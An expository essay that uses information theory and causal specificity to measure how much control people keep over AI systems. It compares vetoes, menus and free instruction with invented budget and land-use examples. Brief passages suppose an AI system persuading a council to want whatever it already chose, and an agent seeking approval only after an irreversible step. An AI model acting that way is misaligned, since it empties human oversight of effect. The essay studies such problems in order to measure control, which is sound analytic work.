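# Veto and steering: measuring how finely people control what AI systems do

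## Approving what an AI prepares and directing what it does

Human control over an AI system ranges from veto to steering. A veto lets a person only accept or reject an option that someone else has prepared, while steering lets a person determine which of many possible outcomes comes about. People often describe both as "oversight" or "human in the loop". Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, offers a way to measure the difference. The philosophy of causation is also needed, because the measure should count only what people bring about, not outcomes that merely coincide with their wishes.

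In an invented example, two cities use the same AI system to prepare their yearly budgets. Each budget has ten lines (roads, schools, libraries and so on) with four possible funding levels per line, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible budgets. In the first city, the system drafts a complete budget and the council votes it up or down. If the council rejects it, last year's budget stays in force. In the second city, the council sets every line, and the system does the arithmetic and the legal wording. For the council with the veto, the AI system is the proposer, meaning whoever prepares the option that a person approves or rejects, and last year's budget is the status quo, meaning the outcome that follows a rejection.

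Both councils are "in control" in the ordinary sense, since no new budget takes effect without them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writing on the loss of control to AI seldom defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to attain them reliably. They treat a goal as a set of acceptable states of the world.

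The two councils already differ a little under that definition. The steering council can choose any set of budgets, even a set of one, and get a budget from it. The council with the veto can only choose between the draft and last year's budget. If both meet a goal, or neither does, its vote makes no difference to that goal, so it controls only the goals that exactly one of the two budgets meets. It may control whether library funding falls this year but not whether the funding doubles. Chin and colleagues add that control is not all or nothing, but their definition only separates the goals a council controls from those it doesn't, and does not measure how much control it has.

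### Why anyone wants a number

The demand for measuring how much control people have comes largely from worries about slow change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power, as machines take over the labor and thinking that all three now need from humans. They picture countries where citizens are nominally sovereign and still vote, but the important decisions no longer have any connection to what citizens want. A council that keeps its veto but no longer sets the lines is a small, mild example of the same change.

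Kulveit and colleagues say that addressing this process requires being able to "detect and quantify it". The indicators they propose include AI's share of GDP (as a category separate from labor and capital), the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether humans can follow it.

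The budget case shows the problem with tallying decisions. A tally has to credit the approved budget to either the AI system or the council, and both choices misstate the role of the council, which didn't write the budget but could have vetoed it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point for measurement. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence.

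Later work has not closed the gap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment clearly, and treats that framework as missing even for military systems alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but only as conceptual shorthand, so nobody could use it to tell whether the council with the veto stands at 0.1 or 0.6. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, offers a more useful hint. It links the problem to the range of actions through which people can express their values. That range narrows as systems exclude people, and it can be counted.

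### Levels, gates and switches

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-level scale from full human control to full automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion only after the human agrees, and at level 6 it goes ahead by itself unless the human objects within a limited time.

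The scale orders its levels sensibly but doesn't measure the distance between them. "A few" could mean two budgets or two hundred, and both would get the same level. Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), called the single dimension "mind-limiting" because it represents only cases where more automation brings less human control. He would put automation and human control on separate axes and aim for a high value on both. The steering city fits this model well, since the system may do nearly all of the work while the council still determines every line of the budget.

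Newer scales for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are still ranked. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. A consultant may be unable to edit the agent's plan directly but can request any change, and the agent then revises the plan. An approver gives permission in specified risky situations. These roles differ in roughly the way steering differs from a veto, and the scale correctly gives the consultant more control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organizations build for themselves, adopts the same five roles and calls for stricter governance at the more autonomous levels.

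Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that the older scale hides a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the process produces no decision unless the human approves. At level 6, the process runs to its end by default, but the human can interrupt or redirect it. Baum and Laux use this causal difference to define two overused terms: the human is "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second.

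The distinction matters a good deal for what happens when people are absent or inattentive. It does not separate the two councils, however. A budget that needs a yes vote has a gate, and so does a budget whose lines the council must fill in. Nor does the switch category pick out the veto, since Baum and Laux count a power to modify the outcome as well as a power to block it. Gate or switch is one question and veto or steering another, and a city could choose any of the four combinations:

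| | Veto | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The draft takes effect only if the council votes yes | No budget exists until the council has set each line |
| Switch | The draft takes effect in ten days unless the council blocks it | The draft takes effect in ten days, and the council may rewrite any line before then |

Baum and Laux argue that having a causal role in a decision does not guarantee oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but oversees nothing. They also discuss someone who watches a system closely and never steps in. This person makes no causal difference to the particular output, but would have intervened if it had been defective. A measure of influence therefore has to cover what would have happened if the person had judged or wanted otherwise, as well as what actually happened.

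Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only with sufficient causal power, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. They rule out "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, such as a broken stop button or a situation in which nobody takes the person's actions into account. Any sensible measure of control would score a pseudo-option at zero. When a person does have some causal power, Sterz and colleagues ask whether it is sufficient for the task, which depends on the context. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a tool that ranks university applicants may need only a committee free to disregard its rankings.

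### Counting with a coin and a die

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the values x that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has two values, each with probability ½, which gives 1 bit, the information in the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. A fair four-sided die has 2 bits, and two such questions identify the face ("Is it 3 or 4?", then "Is it the higher of the two left?"). Unequal probabilities lower the number of bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

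Now connect a coin to a die. A machine flips a fair coin. On heads it shows a 1 or a 2 with equal chance, and on tails a 3 or a 4. Anyone who sees only the number faces a fair four-sided die, so the number Y has an entropy of 2 bits. Someone who knows how the coin X fell still has two equally likely numbers to choose between, which leaves 1 bit. This remainder is the conditional entropy H(Y|X): the entropy of Y for each value of X, averaged with the probabilities of those values. Mutual information is the amount that the knowledge removed:

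I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

If the machine's coin lands heads only a quarter of the time, and heads always gives a 4 while tails gives a 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, the number still behaves like a roll of a fair four-sided die. But knowing how the coin landed now removes only 0.81 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the number, because the coin has only 0.81 bits of entropy. A variable with two possible values carries at most one bit, and less when one value is more likely than the other. The same limit applies to a council's yes-or-no vote.

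*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) applies this arithmetic to text that people produce with a language model. It divides the mutual information between the person's input and the finished text by the text's self-information, which measures in bits how improbable the text was. If a text carries 1,000 bits and the prompt accounts for 300 of them, the human share is 0.3. This measures how much the person determined the text, and it is close to the measure wanted here. But it counts only what the person typed, so someone who reads a finished draft and clicks "approve" has supplied no input. The share also doesn't distinguish a prompt that expresses the person's own aims from one that repeats something the system suggested earlier.

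### Observing a preference and setting one

Mutual information also does not show which variable affects the other. It can be written as either H(Y) − H(Y|X) or H(X) − H(X|Y), so it is the same in both directions (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024, *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*). The coin in the machine caused the number, not the reverse, yet each carries 1 bit about the other. Two variables can share information even when neither affects the other. In a standard example used by Woodward (2007), atmospheric pressure drives both a barometer's reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the weather, but nobody can bring on a storm by moving the needle.

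Moving the needle by hand is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside while leaving the rest of the causal system as it was. This idea matters in the budget case because an AI system can shape what people want as well as what they get. Suppose a third city has only four possible budgets, which favor roads, schools, parks or police. Each year the AI system picks one of the four at random, with equal probability. It writes briefings that persuade the council to want that budget, and it also writes the draft. The council's vote is advisory, so the draft takes effect whatever the council wants.

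An observer who records what the council wanted and what the city got over many years finds that the two always match. The outcome has 2 bits of entropy, and knowing the council's preference removes all of it, so the mutual information between preference and outcome is 2 bits. A council that freely picked one of the four budgets each year would get the same score.

Suppose someone sets the council's preference by rolling a fair four-sided die and changes nothing else. The AI system still settles on one of four budgets with equal chance, so the outcome has 2 bits of entropy whether or not we know the die roll. The preference and the outcome therefore share 0 bits of information, which is the right figure for a council that influences nothing.

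In the simplest case of this structure, described by Ay and Polani in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006), two variables that each copy one random bit share 1 bit of correlation but have no causal flow between them. Ay and Polani compare their method to putting dye into a river, which shows where the water goes because the river normally contains no dye. A die roll works the same way because nothing else in the city depends on it. Observed and interventional probabilities agree only where there is no common cause (Janzing et al., *Quantifying causal influences*, 2012), so a city that gets its briefings and drafts from one system cannot assume the two probabilities match.

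To measure a council's control over a budget procedure, we need to know how the procedure would respond to each preference the council might have. We can't set the council's preferences directly, but we can often work out the response from the rules or test it with trial instructions and votes.

Observation can also miss influence that exists. Suppose a council freely chooses among the four budgets and has wanted schools every year on record. The outcome never varies, so its entropy and the observed mutual information are both 0. But if someone set the council's preference to parks, the city would get parks.

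A measure's baseline determines whether it detects the council's power. Simoes and colleagues study causal information gain, which is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone intervenes minus the average uncertainty that remains after each intervention. For the council that always wants schools, the result is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. They show that causal information gain can even be negative, because setting a variable sometimes makes the outcome harder to predict. A measure that captures this council's power has to use the spread of outcomes that the interventions produce as its baseline. If a fair die chooses the preferences, that spread is 2 bits, no uncertainty remains once the preference is known, and the council scores 2 bits. Simoes and colleagues also prove that the remaining uncertainty never exceeds this spread, so a measure with this baseline cannot be negative.

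Philosophers of science call the quantity with this baseline causal specificity. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) showed that it has no definite value until someone assigns probabilities to the settings of the cause. For the same council and rules, a loaded die that picked the four preferences with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ would give 1.75 bits.

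## Causal specificity: how a switch and a dial differ

The idea behind causal specificity is older than its measure in bits. It began as a repair to the theory that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, which has trouble with backup causes. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), the philosopher David Lewis describes a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers advance, and would have done so if either officer had kept silent, so the advance depends on neither order alone. But soldiers obey the superior officer when orders conflict, so Lewis concludes that they advance because of the major.

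Lewis's solution is to vary the causes in detail instead of only removing them. If the major's order were changed to "Retreat!" and the sergeant's stayed the same, the soldiers would retreat. If only the sergeant's order were changed, they would still advance. In Lewis's definition, C influences E if a substantial range of alterations of C, none too distant from what actually happened, would have led to a range of alterations of E, at least some of which differ from each other. An alteration can affect when or how an event happens as well as whether it happens, so influence is a dependence of "how, when, and whether upon how, when, and whether". By the same test, the council that the AI system persuaded to want whatever the system had drafted has no influence over the budget, since only a change in the system's choice would change the budget.

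Lewis holds that influence comes in degrees, which depend on how many alterations of the cause there are, how varied they are, and how much the resulting effects differ. He gives no formula for combining these three factors.

Lewis also points out that influence can fail to pass along a chain, using a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants a man named Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, predicts what he will do, and will take control only if he is about to do something else. He does what she wants, so she never steps in. Jones's initial brain state influences the next stage, which includes her decision to stay out, and that stage influences his behavior. But no change in his initial brain state would have changed his behavior, because she would have corrected any deviation. Lewis still counts the initial state as a cause, because he lets causation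 run along a chain of influences. Something can therefore cause an outcome without having influence over it, and control requires that influence.

The same break can occur in an invented city where an AI system drafts a preamble and a spending table. The system writes the preamble to match the council's wishes but ignores them when it fills in the table. The wishes affect the draft, and the draft affects what the city spends, but the wishes don't affect the spending. Anyone who checked the two steps separately would think that the council had some control. A measure of control therefore has to test whether preferences affect the outcome.

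### Two ways for a cause to be specific

In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) uses Lewis's notion to compare causes of the same effect. His example is a radio, whose power switch and tuning dial both affect what we hear. The switch only determines whether there is any sound, while different positions of the dial bring in different stations.

Woodward states the contrast as a condition he labels INF, for "influence". A cause meets the condition well if interventions that set it to many different states each produce a definite state of the effect, if not too many of those states produce the same one, and if most states of the effect can be produced by some state of the cause. The switch does poorly because it has only two states. A dial with eight positions would do hardly better if seven of them produced the same static.

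Woodward separates this from a different sense of "specific", in which one cause goes with one effect. An antibody is specific in this second sense if it interacts with only one type of antigen and that antigen interacts with no other antibody. The relation between smoking and lung cancer is not, since smoking has many other effects and asbestos also causes lung cancer. A switch wired to a single lamp has a one-to-one relation with it (two positions, two results) but very little influence in the sense of INF. One-to-one specificity alone therefore does not distinguish a veto from steering.

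### The measure at work on four patterns

Griffiths and colleagues turned INF into a quantity in *Measuring Causal Specificity*:

I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

The hat on Ĉ means that someone sets the cause by intervention. To calculate the measure, we choose a probability for each setting of the cause and work out how the effect is distributed under each setting. We then average these distributions, weighted by the chosen probabilities, to get an overall distribution of effects, whose entropy is H(E). The conditional entropy H(E|Ĉ) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once we know the setting.

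Four small patterns show how this works. Suppose a council sends the AI system an instruction, and every instruction is equally likely.

- **One-to-one.** There are four instructions, and each produces its own budget. H(E) is 2 bits, nothing remains uncertain after the instruction, and the measure is 2 bits.
- **No dependence.** There are four instructions, but the city gets one of four budgets at random whatever the council asks for. H(E) is again 2 bits, all 2 remain after the instruction, and the measure is 0.
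- **One cause, several effects.** There are two instructions, "build" and "hire". "Build" produces a budget for roads or for parks with equal chance, and "hire" a budget for schools or for police. H(E) is 2 bits, 1 remains, and the measure is 1 bit. The coin that fixed half of a die roll had the same structure.
- **Several causes, one effect.** There are four instructions but only two budgets. "Roads" and "parks" both lead to the construction budget, while "schools" and "police" both lead to the staffing budget. H(E) is 1 bit, nothing remains, and the measure is 1 bit.

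The last two patterns get the same score for opposite reasons. The council that says "build" leaves part of the result to chance. The council that says "parks" determines the result completely, but it would have got the same budget by saying "roads". A yes-or-no vote has the second problem on a much larger scale, because a council could hold thousands of different views about a draft but give only two answers.

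### Why the size of the repertoire matters

The measure cannot exceed the entropy of the settings or the entropy of the effects. To have 20 bits of control, a council needs at least 2²⁰ different instructions and at least 2²⁰ possible budgets, which is exactly how many the ten-line budget allows with four funding levels per line. Fine-grained control therefore requires many possible effects, but having many isn't enough. In the pattern with no dependence, four budgets occur and the council selects none of them.

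Two procedures with the same high mutual information can differ in ways that matter to the person in control. In one hypothetical procedure for the ten-line budget, the council sets five lines and the AI system fills in the other five at random. The outcome has 20 bits of entropy, of which 10 remain after the council's choice, so the mutual information is 10 bits. In another, the council chooses from a catalogue of 1,024 complete budgets. The outcome has 10 bits of entropy and none remain after the choice, so the mutual information is again 10 bits. The council with the catalogue gets exactly the budget it picks, but the catalogue may contain nothing it likes. The council that sets five lines can fund libraries at any level if libraries are among the five, but has no control over their funding otherwise.

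*On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat, 2019) quotes a passage in which Griffiths and colleagues ask for two measures. I(Ĉ;E) measures how much a cause specifies an effect, and H(E|Ĉ) measures how far knowing the cause's setting determines the effect. They ask for both because H(E) varies with the size of the repertoire of possible effects, so neither measure can be calculated from the other.

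### Measures of a one-to-one fit

Bourrat argues that I(Ĉ;E) captures only the range of influence and that one-to-one specificity needs a measure of its own. The proposal is the variation of information:

VI(E;Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E)

H(Ĉ|E) is the uncertainty about the setting that remains once we know the effect, and H(E|Ĉ) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once we know the setting. Their sum is zero only if each setting leads to a single effect and each effect comes from a single setting. Because the sum tends to grow with the number of alternatives, Bourrat divides it by the joint entropy H(E,Ĉ), the uncertainty about the setting and the effect taken together. The result runs from 0 for an exact one-to-one relation to 1 for no relation.

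Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, reply that one minus this score is simply I(Ĉ;E)/H(E,Ĉ). Mutual information can therefore measure one-to-one specificity after all, provided that we divide it by the right entropy. They also divide it by H(E) and by H(Ĉ) separately, and work out the scores for every pattern above except no dependence, whose scores follow from the same formulas. Each number answers a different question about control:

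| Measure | Question about control | One-to-one | No dependence | One cause, several effects | Several causes, one effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(Ĉ;E) | How many bits of the outcome does the choice settle? | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H(E∣Ĉ) | How much stays open after the choice? | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| H(Ĉ∣E) | How much of the choice makes no difference? | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| VI / H(E,Ĉ) | How far is the relation from one-to-one? | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
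| I / H(E) | What share of the variation in outcomes does the choice explain? | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| I / H(Ĉ) | What share of the choice shows up in the outcome? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Gebharter and Eronen take I/H(E) as the measure of causal power and control because it equals 1 whenever manipulating the cause fully determines the effect. This suits their question, whether a mental state can be a cause in its own right when a brain state underlies it, but it is poorly suited to comparing a veto with steering. A council that can only accept or reject a given draft budget still determines which of two budgets takes effect, so its choice explains 1 bit out of 1. A council that sets all ten lines of the budget explains 20 bits out of 20, so the ratio is again 1. The ratio measures how exactly people can pick among the outcomes within their reach, not how many there are. To compare the two councils,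 we need the number of bits.

### Causes that permit and causes that instruct

Developmental biologists distinguish permissive from instructive influences, a distinction that closely resembles the one between veto and steering. In a textbook passage that Bourrat quotes, the biologist Scott Gilbert uses the textbook itself as an example. Reviewers can persuade Gilbert to change what the chapters say, so their influence is instructive. The publisher and the printer are permissive because the book could not appear without them, but they do not change its content. In an embryo, a signal from the developing eye instructs nearby tissue to become a lens, while the molecules that support the cells only permit this. When a council approves a budget written by an AI system, the council's influence is permissive, like the printer's, and the system's role is like the author's.

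*Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) examines cases in which a simple switch, such as the presence of one protein, triggers the formation of an entire body part. The protein permits the process, but the instructions for it are already in the cells. A cause can thus have large effects while determining almost none of their details. Calcott argues that comparing the specificity of two causes, as Woodward had suggested, is not enough to distinguish instructive causes from permissive ones.

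The radio example shows the difficulty. Bourrat works through Calcott's version, in which the dial has eight positions, each with its own station, and every combination of dial and switch settings is equally likely. The radio is silent half the time and plays each station one-sixteenth of the time, so the sound has an entropy of 2.5 bits. Setting the switch leaves no uncertainty about the sound when it is off and 3 bits when it is on, or 1.5 on average, so the switch contributes 1 bit. Setting the dial leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, since the radio may still be off, so the dial contributes 1.5 bits. The difference of half a bit is small for two such different controls, and with four stations instead of eight, both contribute exactly 1 bit.

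Calcott's answer is a hierarchical analysis, which holds one cause fixed while measuring the other, then compares the results across the fixed values. The dial contributes the full 3 bits when the switch is on and none when it is off, while the switch contributes 1 bit at every dial setting. The switch therefore determines whether the dial has any influence, but the dial never affects the switch's influence.

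A budget with a veto has the same structure, with the draft as the dial, the vote as the switch and last year's budget as silence. Suppose the AI system picks one of the 4¹⁰ possible drafts at random and a coin flip decides the council's vote. The vote then contributes 1 bit to the outcome and the draft about 10. If the vote is always yes, the draft contributes 20 bits. With the coin-flip vote, adding lines to the budget increases the system's contribution but leaves the council's at 1 bit.

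Bourrat objects that Calcott treats INF as Woodward's only notion of specificity. Calcott introduces "precision", the extent to which each setting of a cause determines a single effect, because he thinks Woodward's analysis lacks it. For Bourrat, precision is only half of one-to-one specificity, since it ignores whether several settings lead to the same effect. Bourrat also thinks that directly comparing two causes does distinguish permissive from instructive causes if we use two measures. For Bourrat, a permissive cause has a lower I(Ĉ;E) than the other causes of the same effect and a higher normalized variation of information. With sixteen stations, the dial has an I(Ĉ;E) of 2 bits and a normalized variation of information of 0.6, while the switch has 1 bit and 0.67, so the dial is instructive and the switch is permissive.

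With eight stations the proposal is inconclusive. The dial still has more bits, but its relation to the sound is slightly further from one-to-one (0.625 against 0.6 for the switch). Bourrat accepts this and says that the distinction loses its appeal for dials with fewer than ten positions. That is hard to believe of an ordinary radio. The odd result comes from assuming that the radio is off half the time. If it is on nine times in ten, the eight-station dial has 2.7 bits and a score of 0.22, while the switch has 0.47 bits and a score of 0.85, so the result is clear. Holding the switch on, as Calcott's method allows, gives a figure for the dial that doesn't depend on how often people turn the radio off. This helps with a council that has a veto, because we can calculate what the AI system determines when the council says yes without guessing how often the council says yes.

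### Comparing with what would happen anyway

People sometimes want to know how much more predictable an outcome becomes if they act. Causal information gain, whose baseline is the uncertainty before anyone intervenes, answers that question. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, introduced it to help users of machine learning find out which variables give them control over a result. With H₀(E) for the baseline, it is

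causal information gain = H₀(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

Their example is an ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high. Warm weather and advertising both raise sales, and warm weather also makes more people wear shorts. In the observed data, the mutual information with sales is 0.56 bits for the number of people in shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so an owner who used it to decide what to change would try to get more people to wear shorts. The causal information gain is 0 for shorts, because wearing them doesn't affect sales, and 0.41 bits for advertising.

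Causal specificity gives a different figure for the same shop because its baseline is the entropy of sales after the interventions. If a fair coin decides each day whether to advertise, sales have 1.5 bits of entropy, 1 bit remains because of the weather, and the specificity is 0.5 bits. If the shop instead advertises every day, the gain is still 0.41 bits, since sales are now always medium or high and therefore easier to predict than before. The specificity is 0, because the owner's action never varies and so can't explain any differences in sales. The gain thus measures the effect of adopting a policy, while the specificity measures the influence of choosing between policies.

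Even people with real power can have a negative gain. Consider a variant of the council that has always wanted schools, so H₀(E) is 0. If it wished for parks, a coin toss would decide between a park in the north and one in the south, while each of the other three wishes would lead to exactly one budget. If a fair four-sided die sets the wish, an average of 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the budget remains once the wish is known, so the gain is −0.25 bits. The specificity is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2 bits, which is right for a council that can steer the city toward any of four purposes.

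The gain can also be 0 when an intervention has a large effect on an outcome that does vary, as Simoes and colleagues show with a constructed case. Suppose an intervention lowers the chance of an outcome from 90% to 10%. The entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after, so the gain is 0. If a fair coin chooses between a setting that gives a 90% chance and one that gives 10%, the specificity is 0.53 bits.

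The difference in baseline has caused some disagreement about what Griffiths and colleagues meant. Simoes and colleagues say their gain generalizes the measure in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, and they take H(E) in that measure to be the entropy before any intervention. Gebharter and Eronen calculate the measure from the distribution after intervention, which makes it symmetric, as mutual information should be. The two versions agree if nothing else affects both cause and effect and if the interventions set the cause to each value as often as that value occurs naturally.

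The baseline also affects how a measure behaves along a chain of causes. In ordinary information theory, if X affects Z only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Simoes and colleagues find that causal information gain breaks this rule. In their example, setting X gives a gain of 0.5 bits for Y and 1 bit for Z. Setting X leaves two possible values of Y, but both lead to the same value of Z, so Z becomes certain while Y does not. Causal specificity follows the rule because it is an ordinary mutual information calculated after the interventions. For a given draft, a council's preferences affect the budget only through its vote, so the one-bit limit on the vote also applies to the preferences, however detailed they are.

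## Veto, menu and free instruction compared in bits

A small invented example is the easiest way to test the one-bit limit on a vote. A city owns an empty lot and has eight plans for it. Four are buildings (a clinic, a library, a school or housing) and four are open ground (a park, a garden, a playground or a sports field). The council prefers exactly one of the eight. An AI system prepares the proposals and carries out what the council decides. If the council approves nothing, the lot stays empty.

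### Four variables

The model has four variables. P is the council's preference, D is the proposal (a draft plan or a menu of plans), A is the council's answer, and E is the outcome, meaning what ends up on the lot. To measure the council's influence, we set P by rolling a fair eight-sided die and leave everything else unchanged, so P has 3 bits of entropy. For now, we assume the AI system's proposal does not depend on P. Real councils favor some plans more often than others, and a real system may misread an instruction or draft with the coming vote in mind. We leave out these complications so that we can calculate every figure exactly.

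Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give the closest published model in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A human with one of N goals acts alongside a robot that doesn't know the goal, and the world moves through a sequence of states. Their "goal revelation" is the mutual information between the goal and that sequence. They normally treat the N goals as equally likely, so it is at most log₂ N bits, or 3 bits for eight goals. It is 0 if the human would act the same way whatever the goal. Their examples are robots and interfaces rather than vetoes and menus, but the human's goal plays the same part as the council's preference.

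### One answer

Suppose the AI system drafts the clinic and the council can only accept or reject it. A strict council says yes only if the clinic is the plan it prefers, which happens for one roll of the die in eight. Once we know the preference, we know the outcome, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the outcome:

I(P;E) = ⅛ log₂ 8 + ⅞ log₂ (8/7) = 0.375 + 0.169 = 0.54 bits

A lenient council that wants any kind of building prefers the clinic to an empty lot. It approves the clinic under four of the eight preferences, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the most a single vote can give. The mutual information is 0.81 bits if two preferences lead to approval and 0 if all eight do.

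The veto gives the strict council fewer bits of control than the lenient one because the strict council's answer is nearly always no. The effect grows with the number of plans. For the ten-line budget, which has about a million possible versions, a council that approved only the exact budget it wanted would have about 0.00002 bits of control.

These figures hold the draft fixed, as Calcott did for the radio dial. If the AI system picks plans at random and we pool the cases without looking at the drafts, the strict council's figure drops to 0.375 bits and the lenient council's to 0.5, because we can't learn what the council wanted from an empty lot unless we know which plan it turned down.

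Now suppose the AI system offers a menu of four plans: the clinic, the school, the park and the playground. If the council accepts a near substitute when its preferred plan is missing, it takes the clinic instead of the library, the school instead of housing, the park instead of the garden and the playground instead of the sports field. It then chooses each plan under two of its eight possible preferences, which gives it 2 bits. If the council refuses the whole menu unless its preferred plan is there, it chooses each of the four plans one time in eight and the lot stays empty half the time, which also gives it 2 bits.

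With free instruction, the council names any of the eight plans and gets it, so it has the full 3 bits.

| Procedure | Bits of the outcome that the preference settles | Chance that the council gets the plan it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, strict council | 0.54 | 1/8 |
| Veto, lenient council | 1 | 1/8 |
| Menu of four distinct plans | 2 | 1/2 |
| Free instruction | 3 | 1 |

The last column is there because bits don't measure satisfaction. If the AI system always built the plan listed after the requested one, the council's preference would still settle 3 bits, but the council would never get what it asked for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this in general. In their small example with two goals, a working interface and one with the goals swapped both score 0.9 bits, but the human succeeds 90% of the time with the working one and never with the other.

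A veto is a menu of two items, the draft and the status quo. Doubling the number of items on a menu adds at most one bit, so the gap between menus and free instruction widens as the number of possible outcomes rises.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also divide the missing bits into those lost to aliasing, where different goals lead to the same behavior, and those lost to ambiguity, where different behaviors lead to indistinguishable results. In 50,000 simulated situations with five goals and eight possible actions, an average of 0.50 of the 2.32 bits got through. Ambiguity accounted for 1.69 bits and aliasing for 0.14, so most of the loss came from noise between action and result. The strict council's veto, by contrast, loses 2.46 of its 3 bits, all to aliasing, because seven different preferences produce the same "no", so a more reliable AI system would not recover any of them.

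### Why the outcome can't carry more than the answer

Causal specificity can't grow along a chain of causes because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on information theory, proves in a few lines. With the draft fixed, the chain here runs from the preference through the answer to the outcome. We can expand the information that the answer and the outcome together carry about the preference in two ways:

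I(P;A,E) = I(P;A) + I(P;E|A)

I(P;A,E) = I(P;E) + I(P;A|E)

Here I(P;E|A) means the information that the outcome adds once we know the answer. It is 0, because the draft and the answer already determine what ends up on the lot. The other extra term, I(P;A|E), can't be negative. Therefore

I(P;E) ≤ I(P;A) ≤ H(A)

A yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of entropy, a choice among four plans at most 2, and a choice among eight at most 3. The AI system can't recover details of the person's preference that a "yes" left out, however skilfully it carries out that "yes".

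The outcome can also carry less information about what people want than their answer does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which covers AI agents in digital and physical settings, describes an agent that asks for approval only after taking an irreversible step, and calls this notification rather than control. If builders have finished the clinic before the council votes, the vote may still carry 1 bit about what the council wanted, but the outcome carries none.

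Information can also get lost when people set a rule and then vote on a draft. Baum and Laux describe oversight in which a person sets limits before the system runs instead of correcting it later. Suppose the strict council first chooses between "buildings only" and "open ground only", and the AI system then drafts the clinic or the park to fit. If we count the rule as part of the answer, the council's answers carry 1.81 bits, 1 from the rule and 0.81 from the vote on the draft. The outcome carries only 1.06 bits, because a rejected clinic and a rejected park leave the same empty lot.

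So far the draft has been fixed and blind to the preference. If we drop both assumptions, the preference can reach the outcome through the draft as well as the answer, and the bound becomes

I(P;E) ≤ I(P;D) + I(P;A|D)

I(P;D) is the number of bits the proposal carries about the preference, and I(P;A|D) is the number the answer adds for someone who has seen the proposal. If proposals don't depend on preferences, I(P;D) is 0 and all the information comes from the answer, but we still need the proposal to interpret it. For example, a lenient council that votes on randomly chosen drafts says yes half the time whatever it prefers, so its votes carry 0 bits about its preferences on their own and 1 bit each with the drafts attached.

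### Seven rejections

A single vote gives a council little control, but a council can vote more than once. Suppose the AI system must offer the eight plans one by one in a fixed order, and the strict council rejects each until its preferred plan comes up. If the council rejects seven plans, the eighth is adopted by default. The council therefore always gets the plan it prefers, and its preference determines all 3 bits, even though it only accepts or rejects options that someone else prepared.

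This doesn't break the data-processing bound, because the answer is now a whole series of votes and can carry more than one bit. The number of offers therefore decides how much the veto is worth. If the city has time for only some of them and the lot otherwise stays empty, the figures for a strict council are:

| Offers before the process ends | Bits | Chance of the preferred plan |
|---|---|---|
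| 1 | 0.54 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1/2 |
| 7, then the lot stays empty | 3.00 | 7/8 |
| 7, then the eighth plan follows by default | 3.00 | 1 |

For a council that accepts only its preferred plan, four offers in a row are worth exactly as much as a menu of four. The last two rows have the same number of bits because an empty lot after seven rejections identifies a preference for the eighth plan just as well as building that plan would, although the council doesn't get the plan it wanted.

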